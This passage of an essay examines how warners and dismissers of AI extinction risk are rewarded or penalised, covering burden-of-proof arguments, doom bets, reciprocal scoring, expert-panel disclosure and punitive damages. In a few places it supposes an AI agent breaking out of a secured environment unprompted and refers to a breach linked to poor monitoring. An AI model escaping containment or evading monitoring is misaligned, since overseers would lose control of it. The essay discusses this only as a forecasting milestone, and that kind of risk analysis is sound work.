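| Campaigner | Rarely | AI companies and their customers | No, but supporters expect warnings | A dated warning that fails |

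A regulator with the power to approve AI models would be in much the same position as a drug regulator. If he approved a model that shut down a hospital, investigators would trace the approval to him, but patients would never know which cures a delayed model might have found. He would therefore have reason to be too cautious about that kind of harm. AI companies would resist him more than the victims of a delayed drug do, especially if the law let them release models unless he could prove a danger. No one would be left to investigate him after human extinction, so only the companies' pressure would influence him on that risk, and he could neglect it while being very strict about smaller disasters.

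An academic who publishes a low estimate has little to fear from victims, because thousands of other people will have said similar things. If she publishes a high estimate, it costs companies nothing until someone acts on it. She probably has more to fear from the colleagues who decide whether to promote her, so the conventional view in her department matters more than the conditions in the table. If she joins an official committee and reassures the public on its behalf, her position becomes much more like that of the scientists in L'Aquila.

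The head of a laboratory can be punished for either mistake. His investors will notice a delayed product within months, and they can replace him. After a breach such as the one at Hugging Face, officials can blame his management by name, and the victims know which company to sue. Unlike Sencer, he would make money from taking the risk, and the money may outweigh his fear of blame.

A campaigner who warns about AI resembles the intelligence analyst. Her supporters expect alarm, and somebody else pays for most of the precautions, so a false alarm hurts her less than it hurts the companies. She may even lose supporters if she becomes less worried. The risks to her are mainly political attacks by the people who would have to pay, and predicting something by a specific date and being wrong. Someone who campaigns against AI regulation faces the opposite pressure, because his supporters expect him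 to be calm.

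## How could both kinds of error be made costly?

Anyone who wants to penalise both errors must first decide how heavily to penalise each. Huw Price, who named the reputation trap, thinks dismissers should meet the higher standard of proof. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in which the burden of proof depends on which error does more harm. An emergency room tests many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack could kill him. Criminal courts do the opposite, acquitting some guilty people so that they convict fewer innocent ones.

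He was responding to Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors complained that doomsday talk fuels an international race to build AI, which suits technology companies, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both complaints concern the effects of the talk, and neither is evidence that the danger is small. The first may also be wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

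Price argues that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to rule out a danger that leading AI scientists take seriously, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He doesn't claim to know how large the danger is. He and the historian Matthew Connelly made an earlier version of the argument in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), where they urged the journal to reconsider.

He also asks whether experts who dismiss the danger have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose an expert has an argument that the risk is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the expert's overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times what the argument implies.

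### Objections to the lower bar

If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, somebody could justify forbidding almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that it is a reasonable worry in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

This reply assumes that those probabilities mean something. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think they don't mean enough for governments to act on. In 2023, Price answered a general form of this objection with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials to support them either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure,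 while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. Somebody still had to decide whether to launch, and anyone who ignores an unreliable probability is in effect treating it as low.

Price acknowledges that it was unusually clear in that case who the experts were, because the engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted. It is less clear who the experts on superintelligence are, because nobody has designed one.

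He says little about the downsides of precautions, beyond acknowledging that time and money are limited. Like his argument about cold fusion, the principle gives more support to studying the danger than to a ban, which might delay a cure for a fatal disease.

The difference matters because Price also suggests a very low limit on acceptable risk. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a crude upper bound for AI that could threaten the species. He doesn't say what counts as a flight for AI. If it is a year, the risk from now to 2100 should stay below about one in 100,000, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is hundreds of times that limit.

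Price says that anyone who complains that unequal burdens of proof are unfair to one side hasn't understood risk management. This dismisses the complaint too quickly if the burden falls on people's estimates. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.1% shouldn't have to say 1% to avoid criticism. An emergency doctor wants an accurate test result, and she allows for the danger of a missed heart attack when she decides how to treat the patient. Similarly, we can hold high and low estimates to the same standard and still act on a low probability.

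Price's principle would nevertheless change speakers' incentives. If critics immediately penalised careless dismissal by 0.5, the baseline warning threshold would fall from 57% to 29%. The dismisser would face this penalty whether or not anyone survived to see the outcome. But if critics can't tell a careless low estimate from a careful one, they will push everyone's estimates up.

### Forecasts that people can check sooner

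*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a manager who wants to know how likely his firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If he promises to pay an adviser for accuracy at the end of the quarter, she does best to say the probability is zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay her. Rewards due after a global catastrophe have the same flaw, so the reward or penalty has to come before the catastrophe or depend on something else.

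People could easily write down in advance what would change their minds, so that they can't explain away an incident like the Hugging Face breach afterwards. Someone who dismisses AI risk might promise to raise his estimate from 0.1% to 5% if, by the end of 2028, an AI agent broke out of a well-secured environment without being told to. If this happened and he stayed at 0.1%, anyone could quote the promise back to him.

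These promises have to balance. Suppose a warner puts the risk at 20%, sees a 30% chance of such a breakout, and would raise her estimate to 41% if one occurred. She then has to lower it to about 11% if none occurs, because the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by probability, should equal her present one. A warner who promises to worry more after bad news but never less after good news is inconsistent.

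Written promises create small versions of L and D that arrive within a few years, but they fail if people argue about the wording, such as what "well-secured" means. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet that handles this problem informally, by making Caplan the judge even though he is one of the bettors. Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy, wins $5,000 if Caplan decides that any of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044.

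A more formal version scores people on earlier events that their long-term forecasts depend on, so that they can be scored while they are still alive. Suppose extinction is possible only if AI first passes some dangerous milestone. A warner gives an 80% chance that AI will pass it by 2030 and a 25% chance of extinction if it does, which makes 20% overall. A dismisser says 10% and 1%, which makes 0.1%. If AI passes the milestone by 2030, the warner's Brier penalty is 0.04 and the dismisser's is 0.81.

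The dismisser now has to raise his estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but he can still say she is wrong about the last step, which nobody can score. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, which suggests that this gap is serious.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasts without knowing the answer:

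1. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Each forecaster discusses the question with her own team and submits an estimate.
3. The organiser finds the median estimate of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer she is to the other team's median. The prize falls with the square of the distance.

The organiser can pay straight away, even for a question about 2100, and the prize is the same whether or not AI later kills everyone. L, G and D therefore do not affect the payment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for this kind of question in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

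A forecaster who expects the other team to be honest and careful should try to find the truth, because she expects them to find it. But the teams could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and they expect careful research to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer.

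The method can also penalize a forecaster for knowing something that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. This is less reassuring if the teams disagree about how to interpret evidence that everyone has read.

Their model shows how much a forecaster would then shade her estimate. If she cares about being right by an amount α, and the prize gives her a reason of strength π to match the others, her best report is

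(α × her own best estimate + π × the median she expects) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If she cares equally about reporting her belief and winning the prize for matching that median, she reports 10.5%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize, she reports 2.9%. Keynes, whom Karger and colleagues list among their predecessors, described professional investors who similarly spent their effort guessing average opinion. If the panel were badly chosen, reciprocal scoring would reward forecasters for repeating its errors.

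They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third at random. The median standardised error, the main measure, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random group, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

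This is encouraging, but participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters whom the researchers paid for accuracy. As Lehmann points out, two teams that can only predict each other's forecasts have less incentive to be honest.

The second study did use two such teams, each of about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many lives various policies would save from COVID-19 in the United States. The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and by late September the count had already reached nearly 317,000.

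In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was about 15%, and their reasons varied.

People cheat more when cheating is easy. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a related method, in which players repeatedly reported a simple signal and earned money when their reports matched. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than players who were paid a flat fee. Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that he could not yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

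*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a different fix, in which traders submit evidence as well as bets and the market settles on the evidence. This could help a lone forecaster who has found something important, but somebody would still have to judge how much weight the evidence deserves.

### Publishing the conflicts of an expert panel

Governments usually get advice from panels whose members have careers to protect and often have interests in the outcome. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask how much the public should know about those interests. Their model, published in September, applies naturally to a panel on whether an AI system is dangerous:

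1. Each expert privately sees some evidence, which is right more often than not. She doesn't know how able she is.
2. She also leans towards one answer, perhaps because a company or a campaign group pays her. Reporting against this leaning has a private cost.
3. All the experts submit sealed yes-or-no reports under their own names.
4. An auditor then publishes nothing about the experts' leanings, or names everyone's leaning, or publishes only how many lean each way.
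5. The truth comes out, and the public revises its opinion of each expert's ability.

Disclosing each expert's leaning is the worst policy for encouraging honesty. If the public knows that a company pays an expert, it discounts her report when it favours the company, but it also excuses the report as what anyone in her position would say, so she loses little reputation by ignoring her evidence. If the public knows only how many experts lean each way, it can't excuse any particular person, and it still notices reports that break the expected pattern.

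In a large panel where almost every expert follows her own leaning, an expert can expect to gain 1 unit of reputation by following her evidence if the auditor names the leanings, 4 if he says nothing and 5 if he publishes the count. Publishing the count gives only about 2.3 units in a panel of three, and it overtakes secrecy when the panel reaches ten. For a given set of reports, the public also learns exactly as much about the truth from the count as it would from the full list of names.

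The figures of 1, 4 and 5 depend on the public eventually learning the truth. Lukyanov and Salakhov also consider what happens if it never does. The initial incentive to follow the evidence then falls to zero under both naming and secrecy, but it is still 3 units for large panels if the auditor publishes the count. One expert's unusual report changes how the public interprets the others' reports, so the experts partly check one another. The result covers only small departures from universal dishonesty and does not show that a panel would become honest.

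Neither version of the model covers extinction forecasts, because the public can eventually learn that humanity survived but can never learn that it went extinct.

In practice, the count hides nothing if outsiders can work out which way each person leans. It is public knowledge that Hubinger works for Anthropic and that LeCun runs his own AI company. The method might suit a panel of less famous engineers whose consulting contracts are private.

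### Bets on the end of the world

A normal bet on extinction is useless to someone who expects extinction, because she can't collect her winnings if she is right. *Betting on bad futures* explains that in 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested paying her up front. She can spend the money before the extinction she expects, and she repays more than she received if the world survives.

Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, on whether AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date (Caplan 2017). Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms, for $250 up front and $500 in 2030 (Caplan, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

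Under the bet, Caplan, who dismisses the risk, pays Yudkowsky in advance and gets his money back only if humanity survives. Yudkowsky is rewarded immediately for his warning and penalized if it appears to be a false alarm. However, he has to repay even if his warnings helped to prevent extinction, or if AI kills a billion people but leaves the rest alive.

The terms of a bet on doom set a break-even probability, which may differ from either bettor's own estimate. Suppose a pessimist receives 100 now and must repay 200 in ten years if the world survives. If she puts the probability of doom at p, she expects to repay 200(1 − p). Ignoring interest, she breaks even when this equals 100, so p is 50%. She expects to gain if she thinks doom is more likely than that, and her opponent expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely.

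But money in ten years is worth less than money now. At 5% interest, the 200 is worth only about 123 today. She breaks even when 123(1 − p) = 100, which gives a p of about 19%. The same terms over the 13 years of Caplan's bet give quite different answers:

| Annual interest above inflation | Break-even probability of doom, 10 years | Break-even probability of doom, 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
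| 2% | 39% | 35% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% |

At interest above about 7.2%, the ten-year bet is a cheap loan that someone with no fear of AI should be happy to take.

Credit risk makes the pessimist's beliefs even harder to infer. She may die, go bankrupt or refuse to pay, and if she sincerely expects the end of the world, she has little reason to save. If there is a 10% chance that she won't repay even though humanity survives, the ten-year break-even probability at 5% interest falls from 19% to under 10%. With a 20% chance, it falls below zero. An observer who sees her take the money can't tell whether she expects the world to end or only expects to avoid the debt. Collateral such as a house would reduce this risk, but it would also leave her less free to enjoy the money.

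Her opponent's side of the bet is easier to interpret. An optimist who lends money at 5% interest must think the combined chance of doom and default is low. But $100 is little to pay for a reputation as someone who bets on his beliefs, so Caplan's original stake is weak evidence of how confident he was. Larger bets are more informative. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* reports a bet of €10,000, and one participant in the discussion said that the sum had to be significant to have an impact.

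### Damages for near misses and rewards for prevention

Courts can't fine a company after extinction, and after a smaller catastrophe they may be unable to collect full damages because the company can't pay them, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when a company's AI causes harm that the company can pay for, and base the amount on the uninsurable risk the company took.

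Suppose a careless release carries a one in 10 million risk of extinction. At $7 million per life, the expected loss for eight billion people is $5.6 billion. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in court, the extra award has to be $56 billion for the company's expected payment to equal that loss. This would make D very large for the company without an extinction having to happen first.

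The court would have to estimate the risk of extinction, which is the number in dispute. Even Coxon said that today's models pose no risk of extinction, so a court might have added nothing to the award for the breach at Hugging Face. A higher estimate would soon bring back the judgment-proof problem. At a risk of one in 100,000, the award would be $5.6 trillion, more than Anthropic and OpenAI are worth together. A company could also respond by hiding its near misses. And a commentator who told the public not to worry would not be liable, since he released nothing.

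If prevention were rewarded, so that the warner gained 1 from an averted disaster instead of losing 1, the baseline threshold would fall from 57% to 44%. The ozone researchers received something like this reward, but only after others had confirmed the chemistry.

The prize committee has to tell averted disasters from false alarms. If it can't, and it rewards half of the warnings that aren't followed by a disaster, the gains and losses from those warnings cancel out on average. Anyone who thinks a visible disaster is even slightly possible can then expect to profit from warning. A safer rule would reward people who demonstrate a specific fault, as software companies do when they pay outsiders for finding bugs. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the breach could have qualified without revealing their names to the public. But someone whose warning rests on a general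 argument about superintelligence has no fault to demonstrate yet.

### Judging how people reasoned

An audience can also judge the reasoning behind an estimate as soon as the speaker publishes it, so the penalty for careless work would be the same in all four outcomes, including extinction. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on people who expected to have to justify their judgements. These people tended to think more self-critically if they knew they would have to do so before they made up their minds, didn't know what the audience believed, and expected questions about their reasoning rather than the result. Those who knew the audience's view tended to move towards it.

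Under this approach, Sencer's swine flu advisers could have defended vaccinating people by pointing to their private estimates, even though no pandemic came. But Sencer would have found it harder to defend a memo that left those estimates out.

Reviewers could ask alarmists and dismissers the same questions: what probability they give to catastrophe, by what date, what evidence would change their estimate, and how likely their main argument is to be wrong. Anyone who calls for a precaution should also have to estimate its cost, and anyone who opposes it should have to estimate the chance of catastrophe without it. An answer that says only "not worried" would fail this review, as would one that gives a 99.99% chance of doom with no deadline.

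But reviewers have colleagues and reputations too. One who thinks the risk is 1% will probably find more faults in an argument for 20% than in an argument for 0.1%. A fluent speaker can also make a weak argument look careful. Having reviewers from both camps would help expose such faults, but they might not agree on a verdict. The two camps in the 2023 exercise were still far apart after eight weeks of debate.
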